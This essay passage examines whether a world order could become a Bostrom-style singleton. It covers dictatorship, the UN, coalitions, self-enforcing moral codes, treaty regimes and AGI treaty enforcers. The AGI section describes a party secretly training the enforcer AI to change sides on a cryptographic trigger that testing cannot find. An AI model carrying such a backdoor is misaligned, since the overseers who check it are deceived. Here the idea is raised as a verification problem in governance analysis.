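A world dictatorship has the simplest decision procedure of the three, because one person settles every question. That doesn't guarantee unity, because the dictator needs thousands of officers and officials to carry out the decisions, and each of them obeys partly because the others do. If a small group of commanders could remove the dictator whenever they agreed to, that group would be the top-level agency, whatever the constitution said. Amadori and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether a state that won a race to superintelligence could maintain its internal stability. Shulman's copied officials are one imagined remedy, because a dictator who could copy a loyal official a million times would no longer depend on the loyalty of strangers.

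The United Nations is the nearest thing to a world government that has existed. Bostrom counts it and the League of Nations, both of which grew out of world wars, as the two most ambitious attempts to set up a limited world government. On paper, the UN Charter of 1945 comes close to Weber's monopoly on legitimate force. It forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, allows self-defence only until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, and obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions.

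The rest of the Charter shows why it does not. The Security Council has fifteen members, and any decision that isn't procedural needs nine votes in favour, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. Each of the five can therefore block any measure against itself or its friends, so the organisation can never lawfully coerce the states with the greatest power to threaten it. They can also block any amendment to the Charter, so the other members cannot abolish the veto.

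The Council also could not enforce its decisions alone. The Charter asks members to place troops at its disposal under special agreements, but no member has ever concluded one. The organisation's peacekeepers belong to national armies, and their governments can withdraw them. The organisation cannot tax anybody either. The General Assembly divides the budget among the members, and a state that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote in the Assembly, but no official can enter the country to collect the debt. The Charter also bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Council enforces peace.

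Repairing only one of these defects would not be enough. Without the veto, the Council could order a nuclear power to disarm, but it would need other states' armies to enforce the order, and those states could refuse. If it acquired a large army but kept the veto, any permanent member could block the army's use. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority. According to Dialogue Review, the plan collapsed because Stalin saw that the Western powers could easily outvote the Soviet Union. A great power gives up its veto only if it trusts the majority or cannot refuse, and neither was true of the Soviet Union in 1946.

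### A dominant coalition

A coalition makes decisions by bargaining among its members, and its strength is the sum of their armies and economies. If it includes all the major powers, no outsider can challenge it, and it can tax anyone it has defeated or redraw their borders. The threat to its supremacy comes from its own members, because each keeps the means to fight the others.

Alliances normally dissolve once the danger that created them has passed. The United States and Britain defeated Germany together with the Soviet Union in 1945, and within a few years the two sides were preparing for war against each other. Victory can also give allies something to fight over. In the First Balkan War of 1912–13, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro took most of the Ottoman Empire's European territory. Bulgaria was dissatisfied with its share and attacked Serbia and Greece about a month after the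 peace treaty.

A simple example shows why spoils are hard to divide. Suppose that three equally strong allies have won a prize worth 12 and take 4 each. Any two of them could overpower the third and take 6 each. The excluded ally could then offer one of the pair 7 to change sides, keeping 5 for itself. No division is safe, because each ally belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' holdings add up to 24. At least one pair must therefore hold 8 or less, and it could take all 12 by turning on the third ally. If the attackers would lose more than 4 in the fighting, however, the equal division is stable, because their losses would exceed their gain. An alliance of this kind survives when war among its members would bring the attackers heavy losses, and a new weapon that greatly reduces those losses can destroy it.

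The allies could promise never to attack one another, but nobody outside the alliance can enforce the promise, and it becomes harder to keep as their strengths change. If two allies start out equal and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 1 per cent, the first will be twice as strong after about 35 years. Even if it sincerely promises today not to demand a larger share later, the slower ally has no reason to rely on that promise and may prefer to fight while the two are still equal.

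The permanent alliance that Bostrom counts as a kind of singleton would rest on binding promises. He suggests that advanced beings might be able to use technology that scans minds and controls motivation to commit themselves permanently to one alliance, in a way that others could verify. In a general conflict, rival coalitions would then bid for the support of those who had not yet taken sides. After the victory, nobody in the winning coalition could change allegiance, so even a weak member that had negotiated good terms would be safe. In the example of the three allies, no two could turn against the third.

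The allies' commitments have to be both verifiable and permanent. If permanent commitments could not be checked, each ally would suspect the others of faking and might strike first. Verifying that everyone was loyal today would give no assurance about next year unless the commitments were also permanent. Scanning a president's mind would do little to bind the next president, so an alliance of states would have to examine every new leader before they took office, along with anyone else who could seize the army.

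The alliance would also have to meet Bostrom's condition that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. A pact that dealt only with war among the original members would not be enough, because new kinds of beings or organisations could emerge within the alliance and challenge it. The alliance might need to tax different types of agents at different rates and ban the creation of the most dangerous types.

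Shulman describes how distrustful partners might do the checking. Two states, each with a government staffed by copies from its own superorganism, could form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. They could run each team inside a program whose code anyone could read, and let it search either country for violations. Every member of a team could raise the alarm independently. The team's outgoing messages would be public, and short enough that nobody could hide a code in them. The partners would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, which would erase their memory of any military secrets. Shulman thinks that many superorganisms could join such a system and form a global singleton. Neither side would have to trust the other's inspectors, but the scheme relies on copied minds that nobody yet knows how to make, and on both sides being able to verify the hardware that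 runs them.

Permanent loyalty also does not determine what the alliance will do. Members who could never betray one another might still disagree about whether to ban a new technology, and in deciding they would face the same difficulties as the council that voted inconsistently about using force.

A coalition becomes a government when a member that loses a vote can no longer take back its army and its money. Members of NATO, the Western military alliance, decide by consensus, each choose what help to send if another member is attacked, and may leave on a year's notice. If they created a joint command but kept the right to recall their troops, NATO would still be a coalition. If they gave up that right, paid a common tax, and let a common court settle disputes about the troops and the tax, NATO would be a federation, even if they still called it an alliance. The change could take decades,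 and the members might not agree on when it happened.

Bostrom's permanent alliance could become a singleton without taking its members' armies away, as a federation does. It would instead make sure that no commander ever wanted to use an army against a common decision. The alliance might have no common treasury or police, and no single body would hold a monopoly of force. Its unity would depend entirely on its members' commitments, and a member whose commitment failed would already have an army with which to break away.

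## Can a moral code be a singleton without a ruler?

The permanent alliance would depend on a technology that fixes its members' motives. Bostrom also describes an order that could do without such technology because its moral code would be self-enforcing. Each party would find it in its own interest to follow the code, even with no outside authority to compel it. If such a code spread to everyone, the world could be a singleton even though no government, machine or council gave orders. The code's followers, acting together, would be the top-level agency.

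### How a code could become universal

Such a code would require followers to give one another preferential treatment, which might include lending at lower interest or coming to one another's defence. This brings little benefit while the followers are few. As their number grows, outsiders miss out on more, until even people who care nothing for the code's ideals gain by adopting it. Each new follower adds to the benefit of joining, and eventually everyone adopts the code. Bostrom's conditions are that enough agents accept the code in the first place and that monitoring and enforcement are sufficiently feasible.

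A simple model connects these conditions. Let *c* be what an agent loses by following the code, and *b* what it gains if everyone favours it. A share *p* of agents follow the code, and they detect a non-follower with probability *q*. A follower receives *pb* − *c*. A non-follower passes for a follower with probability 1 − *q*, so it receives *p*(1 − *q*)*b* on average. The difference is *pqb* − *c*, so an agent gains by adopting the code when *p* is above the tipping point, *c*/(*qb*). If *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, the results are as follows.

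| Chance of detecting a non-follower | Tipping point | Gain from following once everyone else does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | None | −0.2 |

When the chance of detection is 0.5 and 60 per cent of agents follow the code, a follower gets 1.4 and a non-follower gets 1.2, so the code spreads. If only 40 per cent follow it, a follower gets 0.6 and a non-follower gets 0.8, so the code shrinks. If the chance of detection is below 0.25, the code cannot last, because each agent would gain by quietly dropping it even if everyone else kept it.

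Mistakes also raise the tipping point. If followers wrongly treat one genuine follower in ten as an outsider and detect real outsiders half the time, the tipping point rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent of agents. The code's chances therefore depend heavily on how well people can check on one another. Bostrom lists reliable lie detection among the technologies that might help a singleton to form, and he expects cryptography to hinder singletons that rely on strong central control. Cryptography might also hinder a moral code by hiding violations, but it could help followers prove their good standing to strangers.

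In the model, nobody has a reason to be among the first followers, who make the full sacrifice and get almost nothing back. But an agent's benefit depends on the share of followers among those it deals with. A code could take hold in one town where most people follow it, and spread from there, even if hardly anyone elsewhere had heard of it. People could also make their commitment conditional. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and two colleagues, in which individuals first signal that they are willing to punish cheats and go ahead only if enough others signal too. Similarly, people could pledge to follow a code once half the world had made the same pledge.

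Differences in power are harder to deal with. In the model, favoured treatment is worth the same to everyone, but a state with the world's strongest army needs few favours. If that state gains only 0.8 from such treatment and loses 1 by adopting the code, it will stay outside however many others join. The agent with the least reason to adopt the code may therefore be the one most able to threaten it, and there is no singleton while that agent stays outside.

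People also have loyalties to families, firms and nations. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) extended earlier models of reputation to include people who belong to several groups at once. Under a range of realistic conditions, reputation in a smaller group undermined reputation in a larger one. For instance, an official who gives a contract to a cousin may lose the respect of strangers but gain more respect from family.

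A second code could also stop the first from spreading. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* models populations that prefer different behaviours. If agents gain more from following their own preference than from conforming, both behaviours persist unless agents punish one another. The world might then settle into two moral blocs, each favouring its own members.

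### Who punishes those who fail to punish?

The tipping-point model assumes that followers will always penalise the outsiders they detect. Guala's *Reciprocity* distinguishes theories in which people deter free-riders with little sacrifice from theories in which they make a real sacrifice to punish them. Refusing somebody a loan takes little sacrifice, but disarming a violator who is building weapons takes much more, so each follower would prefer to leave the job to someone else. The first serious violation may therefore destroy even a universally obeyed code if nobody defends it.

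In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed metanorms as a solution. These norms require people to punish those who fail to punish violations. He tested the idea in a simulation of 20 agents. An agent's boldness determined how much risk of being seen it would accept to break a norm, and its vengefulness was the chance that it would punish a violation it saw. Breaking the norm gained an agent 3 points and took 1 point from every other agent. Punishing a violation took 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the offender. After every four rounds, the most successful agents left two copies of themselves and the least successful left none, with occasional random mutations.

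Axelrod ran this five times for 100 generations each and got three quite different outcomes, but he correctly concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Punishing offenders benefited everybody but lowered the punisher's own score, so vengeful agents did worse than lenient ones. He then let agents impose the same penalty of 9 on anyone they saw sparing an offender. In all five new runs, agents came to keep the norm and punish violations.

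Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm with metanorms was almost always in force, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. An agent that spares an offender avoids a loss of 2, but each of the 18 other agents may notice and impose the penalty of 9. Even if all of them punish whatever they see, an agent still gains by being lenient when each one's chance of noticing is below about 1 in 80. Once the norm is in force, the few remaining violations are ones that hardly anybody is likely to see, so leniency carries little risk. Agents become more lenient, others become bolder in response, and the norm collapses.

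Long periods can also pass without violations. Vengefulness then makes no difference to an agent's success, so it drifts at random, sometimes so low that the next offenders escape punishment.

The outcome depends heavily on the simulation's parameter values. When one agent punishes another for leniency, both incur a loss. Galan and Izquierdo cut both losses to a tenth, which they consider more realistic because people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but seldom at those who failed to complain. The norm then collapsed quickly. But when they restored the original losses and raised the gain from breaking the norm from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because more frequent violations gave agents more occasions to punish leniency. A simulation of twenty agents is a poor guide to how long humanity would keep a moral code, but it gives a reason to doubt that a code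 would be safe once everyone had adopted it, since a long period of obedience could itself weaken the code.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that punishment can sustain cooperation without metanorms, which call for punishing those who fail to punish. It also questions whether real people do this. In the paper's simulations, a free-rider who has been punished cooperates whenever the punisher is present, so the punisher can gain more than it loses by punishing. Agents also punish only some of the time and move among several groups. Punishment and cooperation evolved easily under these assumptions, but the largest groups had 25 members, and each agent had to recognise whoever had punished it. These conditions would be much harder to meet among billions of strangers.

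### A stable code can be a bad one

The same mechanism that protects a good code can protect a harmful one. This is the best-known result of *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992). As Krasnow and colleagues recount, Boyd and Richerson first modelled punishers who induced free-riders to cooperate. If punishing benefited the punishers overall, the population settled into a mixture of punishers, free-riders, and cooperators who left the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) say that punishers remain a modest share of such a population because cooperators who do not punish can exploit them. In a second model, punishers also punished cooperators who failed to punish, which could stabilise any behaviour, whether or not it helped anyone.

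Suppose that 100 people each lose 5 a year by following a rule that benefits nobody. Anyone who breaks the rule is punished and loses 20. Each person who joins in the punishment loses 1, but anyone who refuses to join in also loses 20. Each person therefore does better by obeying the rule and helping to punish anyone who breaks it. Everyone obeys, so the community loses 500 a year, and nobody loses anything by punishing because there is no one to punish. All 100 people might privately want to abolish the rule, but none of them can safely be the first to break it.

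*Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* similarly argues that repeated dealings in general can sustain any outcome people might have agreed to if they could write enforceable contracts, whatever the size of the society. The harder problem is which of the many possible arrangements people end up with.

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues tested whether people would enforce a harmful norm. They put subjects in groups of four and gave them money to keep or contribute. Each unit contributed returned 0.2 to every member, so the group lost 0.2 units overall. Subjects contributed an average of 0.7 units per round when they could not punish one another and 3.4 when they could. Over the whole experiment, those who could punish ended up with 10.8 fewer units each. In a second experiment, more than half of subjects said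 others would consider it very inappropriate to contribute nothing, although contributing nothing was best for the group.

This does not show that people will enforce any norm. Each unit contributed still gave the other three members a total of 0.6 at the contributor's expense, so the norm looked like generosity. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* also suggests a limit, because its participants punished uncooperative behaviour but not mere departures from what most people did. A harmful world code might therefore be more likely to grow out of a decent impulse than an arbitrary rule. Abbink and colleagues mention cultures of honour, in which people must answer trivial slights with violence.

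Competition between societies may have removed some of the worst codes in the past. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that moralistic punishment creates many stable ways of life and that rivalry between groups selects among them. One of their examples is the Nuer, cattle-keepers in southern Sudan whose marriage payments helped them maintain larger tribes, and so field larger forces, than the neighbouring Dinka. In the 19th and early 20th centuries the Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka territory and absorbed many Dinka.

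Krasnow and colleagues doubt that selection of this kind is needed to explain cooperation. It favours strong codes, which are not necessarily good ones, but it can at least remove a code that ruins its followers. If one code became universal, this selection would stop, because no group with a different code would be left to do better.

### How much a code must prescribe

To be a singleton, a universal and stable moral code must also, Bostrom adds, be prescriptive enough to produce effectively coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. A ban on a single practice would not meet this condition. Suppose that everyone permanently refused to keep slaves and joined in punishing anyone who did. They could still fight wars, race to build new weapons and empty the seas of fish. The ban would not give them a common goal to pursue, or a means of raising a tax or settling a border.

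A longer code could do more. It might provide for taxation without a treasury by obliging followers to give a tenth of their income to common defence and to shun anyone who did not. It might settle borders by recognising whoever held each piece of land on a certain date. But followers could disagree about how the code applies to new situations. Suppose the code forbids weapons, and somebody breeds a microbe that cleans up oil spills but could, with small changes, destroy crops. Some followers decide the microbe is a weapon and shun its inventor. Others think the inventor has done nothing wrong, so they punish the shunners for mistreating a fellow follower. Both sides are enforcing the code as they understand it, so more faithful enforcement makes the split worse.

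Sunni Muslims share a revealed law but have no final interpreter of it, and they developed several schools whose jurists rule differently on many questions. The schools largely came to accept one another, which works well where people can live by different rulings. Such acceptance would not work for the microbe, since a single release could affect everyone.

The followers could set up a court to interpret the code, but if nobody could overrule the court, it would be the top-level agency and therefore a ruler. Alternatively, the code could oblige everyone to obey the result of a vote among all followers. The order could then respond to new events without a separate body above the voters. It could pass the test for a single agency, provided it also had a way to deal with contradictory majority votes.

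This version is the best candidate for a singleton without a ruler. It would be a constitution that people enforce on one another, with a procedure for making decisions, which is much more than most people mean by a moral code.

### Convergent values

The other singleton without a ruler that Bostrom describes is one based on convergent values. It would seem at first to need nobody to detect or punish violators, because if everyone came to hold the same values, nobody would want to break the rules.

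Whether this would work depends on what "the same values" means. Two travellers with only enough water for one may fight because each has the same kind of goal, his own survival. Francis I of France reportedly joked that he and the Emperor Charles V agreed perfectly, because both wanted Milan.

People avoid this kind of conflict only if their goals are impartial, meaning that everyone who holds the same goal ranks outcomes in the same order. The two travellers rank outcomes differently if each has the goal "I survive", but identically if both have the goal "as many people as possible survive". A goal that is impartial in this sense can still be unfair. If everyone on Earth wanted above all for one particular emperor to prosper, that goal would be impartial too.

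In the arms race between two states with incomes of 10, each cared only about its own income, so both armed and ended up with 7. If both had wanted the highest total income, each would have disarmed whatever the other did, without needing fines or inspectors, because arming gains a state 2 but costs its neighbour 5.

The states can solve this problem without being fully impartial. Each will disarm if it gives its neighbour's income more than 40 per cent of the weight of its own. But only full impartiality would stop a state from ever enriching itself in a way that leaves the pair worse off. A state that gave its neighbour's income 50 per cent of the weight of its own, for example, would still take 2 for itself if its neighbour lost 3.

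Agents with shared and impartial goals could still fail to coordinate. Two fleets that both want to deflect an asteroid might push it in opposite directions. Because they agree on goals, such agents would not misreport their beliefs to win a vote, as a member of the three-power council might, but they would still have to pool their evidence and settle on one plan. Bostrom is therefore too quick to count the values and their holders as an agency without also requiring some way of making collective decisions.

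Such an order would also be vulnerable to anyone who did not share its values. Suppose one of the two states becomes selfish and arms. If the other considers only their combined income this year, it stays disarmed and accepts 5, because arming in reply would reduce the total from 17 to 14. A more far-sighted state would resist to discourage future aggression, but it would then be punishing a violator, so the order would depend on enforcement.

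It is also unclear why values would converge. Bostrom mentions convergence as a possibility but does not argue that it is likely. Richerson and colleagues observe that populations with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions, and that for most of history institutions changed too slowly for individuals to notice. This evidence comes from societies much less advanced than the ones Bostrom has in mind, so it does not rule out convergence. But while nearly all people already share some wishes, such as staying alive and becoming richer, they mostly want these things for themselves.

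## Can a treaty regime be a singleton?

States with different goals can still agree on common rules by signing a treaty. A treaty regime consists of a treaty and the bodies and procedures that carry it out. Some regimes already cover almost every state in the world, but they are not singletons, mainly because no higher authority makes their members comply.

### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

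A treaty among sovereign states must be self-enforcing, since no country has to join and members can withdraw. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two economic models to study how much such treaties can achieve when states share a resource such as the climate or the ozone layer. Protecting such a resource is a coordination problem, because each state would rather leave the work to the others. Barrett concluded that when many states share the resource, treaties can achieve little more than the states would without cooperating. Treaties with many members can be stable, but they tend to form only where they add little.

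Suppose, as a simplified example with invented figures, that 100 states share a polluted sea. Each state can clean up its own factories at a cost of 10, which gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all of them do this, each receives 300 and pays 10, for a net gain of 290. But a state that acts alone pays 10 and receives only 3, so without a treaty no state acts.

The members of a treaty clean up if doing so benefits them as a group. Each clean-up costs 10. It brings a group of three members only 9, so they do nothing, but it brings a group of four 12, so they clean up.

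| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 50 | 140 | 147 |
| 100 | 290 | 297 |

A treaty with four members is stable, because any departure ends it and the departing state loses its gain of 2. A fifth member would gain by leaving, since the other four would carry on and it would get 12 without contributing, instead of 5 as a member. The treaty therefore stays at four members, who get 2 each while the 96 outsiders get 12 each. Together the states gain 1,160, or 4 per cent of the 29,000 they could have had.

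If each clean-up instead gives every state only 0.101, the treaty is worthwhile only if all 100 states join. A single departure would end it, so no state gains by leaving, and universal membership is stable. But each state's net gain is just 0.1, because its clean-up costs 10 and it receives benefits of 10.1. In this model, a stable treaty has barely enough members to make action worthwhile, so no member's net gain can exceed the benefit it gets from one state's clean-up.

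The members could threaten to stop cleaning up if anyone left. Such a threat can keep two states from arming against each other, but it is much less believable among 100 states. To punish one deserter, the other 99 would each have to give up 287, so they would be strongly tempted to forgive the deserter. In Barrett's second model, the states face the same choice repeatedly and can use only punishments that they would not later agree to cancel. The results are as pessimistic as those of the first model.

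The result depends on what the other members do after a state leaves. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) discusses two concepts of stability. Under Barrett's assumption, which is used here, the remaining members stay together and do whatever is best for them. Under the other, a departure breaks up the treaty and every state goes back to acting alone. The payoff of a state that left the universal treaty would then fall from 290 to 0, so nobody would leave. Barrett's assumption seems more realistic for a treaty with many members, because 99 governments would rarely abandon a policy that served them well just because one had left.

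### Penalties and the ozone layer

Members can also penalise outsiders. A state that leaves the universal treaty gets 297 minus the penalty, while one that stays gets 290, so any penalty above 7 makes universal membership stable. The threshold is the same for every treaty with more than four members, because a state that leaves always saves 10 and loses 3.

A small treaty may be unable to impose such a penalty. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.1 from each refusal. The total loss exceeds 7 only when the treaty has more than 70 members, so the treaty has a tipping point, as a moral code does. Members must also keep up the ban when trade with an outsider would be profitable, so they may have to punish members who break it.

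The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses penalties of this kind. According to the World Trade Organization, it entered into force in 1989 and was universally ratified in 2009. The trade rules in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-parties, starting in 1990, and exports to them, starting in 1993. Parties must also refuse new subsidies and aid for exporting equipment that would help a non-party make the chemicals. However, a meeting of the parties can exempt a non-party that fully complies with the controls and submits data to prove it. The penalty is therefore aimed at states that keep polluting, whether or not they have signed.

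Osmani and Tol observe that the standard model of treaties, which predicts small coalitions, cannot explain the protocol's high membership. The trade rules are a plausible explanation. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution, presents such rules as a way to encourage ratification and prevent free-riding. But richer parties also agreed in 1990 to help pay poorer countries' costs, and chemical companies developed substitutes that made compliance cheaper. In the example of the polluted sea, every state would clean up without a treaty if doing so cost less than 3. We therefore cannot tell from universal membership how large a penalty the trade rules could have offset if compliance had stayed expensive.

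If the parties to the protocol cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already controlled, and the decision binds even the parties that voted against it. But adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, and a party can withdraw from the whole protocol on a year's notice.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other parties from acquiring them. It has 191 parties, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that borrows from the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

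A party may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it is the sole judge of whether they have. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but they did not stop the weapons programme.

Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty, found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). By then Iranian lawmakers were promoting a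 bill to leave the treaty, according to John's *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). In November a senior member of parliament was still calling withdrawal a serious national demand, according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

This differs from the Montreal Protocol partly because states can gain more by leaving a nuclear weapons treaty. A trade ban can easily cost a country more than it saves by using an old refrigerant. But a government that believes only nuclear weapons can save it from invasion may accept almost any economic loss, and the governments under the greatest threat have the most reason to leave.

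The treaty also has no forces of its own, so it relies on the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto, or on states acting on their own. Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, bombed Iran, and the United States joined in nine days later. Such attacks may delay a weapons programme, but they also give the attacked country an argument for leaving the treaty, one the Iranian lawmaker used.

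### Treaties with AI enforcers

Advanced AI might give a treaty an enforcer that no single member controls. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that parties with conflicting values could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They present this as a possible solution to commitment problems, in which the parties would all benefit from an agreement but can't trust one another to keep it.

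In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes how one dominant power could make a constitution permanent, and adds that two countries could do much the same with a treaty. They would train an AGI to understand the treaty and to want to enforce it. Every military and police robot in both countries would obey the treaty, stop anyone from building robots that did not, and defer to the AGI when the text was unclear. The countries would store copies of the AGI in several places. As its successors learned and changed, the countries could reload the original to check that the successors still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

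Under such a treaty, a government that decided to break its promise could not rely on its own army. In the example of the polluted sea, the members would no longer need a penalty above 7, because the enforcer could use force to keep the factories clean in any country that broke the treaty. The arrangement resembles Bostrom's permanent alliance, but it fixes the goals of machines instead of the motives of leaders. Both countries might want it because it could spare them a war or an economic conflict.

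MacAskill's main condition is that each country can verify that all military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots in both countries are aligned with the treaty. The parties must confirm that the AGI's real goal is to uphold the agreed text, that it will keep this goal as it learns, and that the machines in service run the software that inspectors examined. They must also confirm that the inventory is complete, since one secret factory could supply a second army. Even if every robot upheld the treaty, a country whose human crews still controlled its nuclear submarines could defy the enforcer.

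Testing the AGI's behaviour would not be enough. Finnveden and colleagues propose simulating many situations, including crises, but they point out that testers cannot produce every input. For example, one party could multiply two very large prime numbers and secretly train the AGI to change sides when it receives those two factors. Recovering the factors from the product can be practically impossible, so the other party could run tests for years without finding the input.

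Inspectors would therefore need to read the AGI's goals from its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make the necessary sacrifices could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough. However, Scher and colleagues described the inner workings of AI systems in 2025 as effectively opaque to human observers. Even with good inspection tools, the parties would have to arrange the handover so that neither gave up control of its forces first.

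### What a present-day design leaves to states

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows how much enforcement a proposal can include without such an AGI. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until that is safe. It would prohibit training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for training runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

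An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the regime. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the regime day to day. The two powers would have great authority over everyone else. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed to them, and other parties could only make recommendations. A withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still come under attack afterwards if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

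However, neither the United States nor China could be outvoted. An inspection at short notice requires the council's consensus, so either of them could block one on its own territory. The technical body would have no intelligence service and would depend mainly on what states chose to report. It would also have no army. Instead, the draft authorises individual states to sabotage or bomb a dangerous project as a last resort, and the council reviews each action. If China gave notice of withdrawal and refused to surrender its chips, the United States would have to decide whether to go to war.

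Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that they left out of the draft. For instance, the United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters that could permanently shut them down. A party that withdrew would then lose its chips without a war, though each would have to trust the other not to use the switches first.

### When a regime becomes a singleton

A treaty regime is a singleton only if it can take up new issues, bind members that want to leave, and defend itself against anyone who resists. The European Union, which rests on treaties, comes fairly close to meeting the first condition. Its laws cover trade, farming, competition and much else, and on many questions a majority of governments can bind the rest. But its members keep their own armies and may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

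A treaty with an AGI enforcer could bind its members and still not be a singleton. A treaty that only banned biological weapons would be too narrow, like a moral code that only banned slavery. The AGI might be strong enough to tax the members, but neither its own goal nor any joint decision procedure would lead it to do so. Bostrom's almost undetectable machine is different because it could step in on other matters if it chose to. To gain that ability, the treaty regime would need a procedure for deciding new questions even when a member objected. It would also have to be stronger than any country that stayed out.

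A treaty regime confined to one issue is not a singleton, but it could grow into one without the parties intending it, because enforcing one ban may require control over many other activities. The draft treaty on superintelligence limits training runs, but it also controls chip factories, restricts research and monitors where researchers work, because each of these could offer a way around the limit. An AGI ordered to uphold a single ban forever would have similar reasons to control anything that might one day defeat it, including new weapons and independent settlements in space.

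A hundred single-issue treaties would not form a singleton, even if every state obeyed them all. A climate treaty might require a tax on imported steel that a trade treaty forbids. Someone would have to decide which treaty prevailed, and who should deal with a problem that no treaty covered. If every state had to accept those decisions and none could leave, whoever made them would be the top-level agency, and the treaties would be its laws.

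## How does a singleton differ from hegemony, unipolarity and universal empire?

Treaties leave the strongest states free to refuse, so a singleton might seem more likely to come from a single dominant state. Scholars of international relations have three terms for such dominance. Unipolarity concerns how states compare in capabilities, hegemony concerns who leads them, and empire concerns who controls whose policy. Whether the world is a singleton is a separate question that depends on whether a second top-level agency exists.

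### Unipolarity

Unipolarity is a distribution of capabilities in which one state is far stronger than any other. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) defines a pole as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states can use to achieve their goals, and that excels in every major kind of capability, including population, territory, economic output, military strength and competent institutions. Wealth or a huge army alone is therefore not enough to make a state a pole. Because the standard is relative, a state can become the only pole without growing if the other one collapses. This is roughly what happened to the United States when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

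Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish a state's resources from the influence it gets from them. The strongest state may not want influence. One strategy the political scientist Monteiro lists in *Unrest Assured* is disengagement, in which the strongest state lets other states redraw borders and change alliances as they please. If it does this, the world is just as unipolar, but no state leads it.

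Monteiro also makes anarchy part of the definition of unipolarity, meaning the absence of any authority above states rather than disorder. The strongest state cannot control all the others, and they act independently on matters they care about more than it does. If it could control the external behaviour of every other state, Monteiro would call it a hegemon, and the system would no longer be unipolar.

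Under this definition, a unipolar world cannot be a singleton, because a singleton has an authority whose decisions nobody can override. A singleton also does not have to develop from a unipolar world. A federation of equally strong states could form one.

### Hegemony and empire

In a hegemony, one state leads the international order and shapes its rules while other states stay sovereign. Lind (2024) quotes the political scientist Robert Gilpin's view that great powers "establish and enforce the basic rules and rights" of the international system. A hegemon does most of this alone. It might set the terms of trade, guard the sea lanes and decide which conquests to recognise, while other states keep their own armies, laws and taxes. It may also use institutions to limit its own freedom of action so that weaker states will accept its lead, as the winners of major wars have done, according to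 Ikenberry's book *After Victory* (2001).

The former diplomat Adam Watson (1992), in *The Evolution of International Society*, uses "hegemony" more broadly, so that a small group of states can hold it jointly, as the five great powers of Europe did after 1815. He also distinguishes hegemony from dictation, because in the cases he studied the leading power and the others bargained continually and kept assessing whether the arrangement still suited them.

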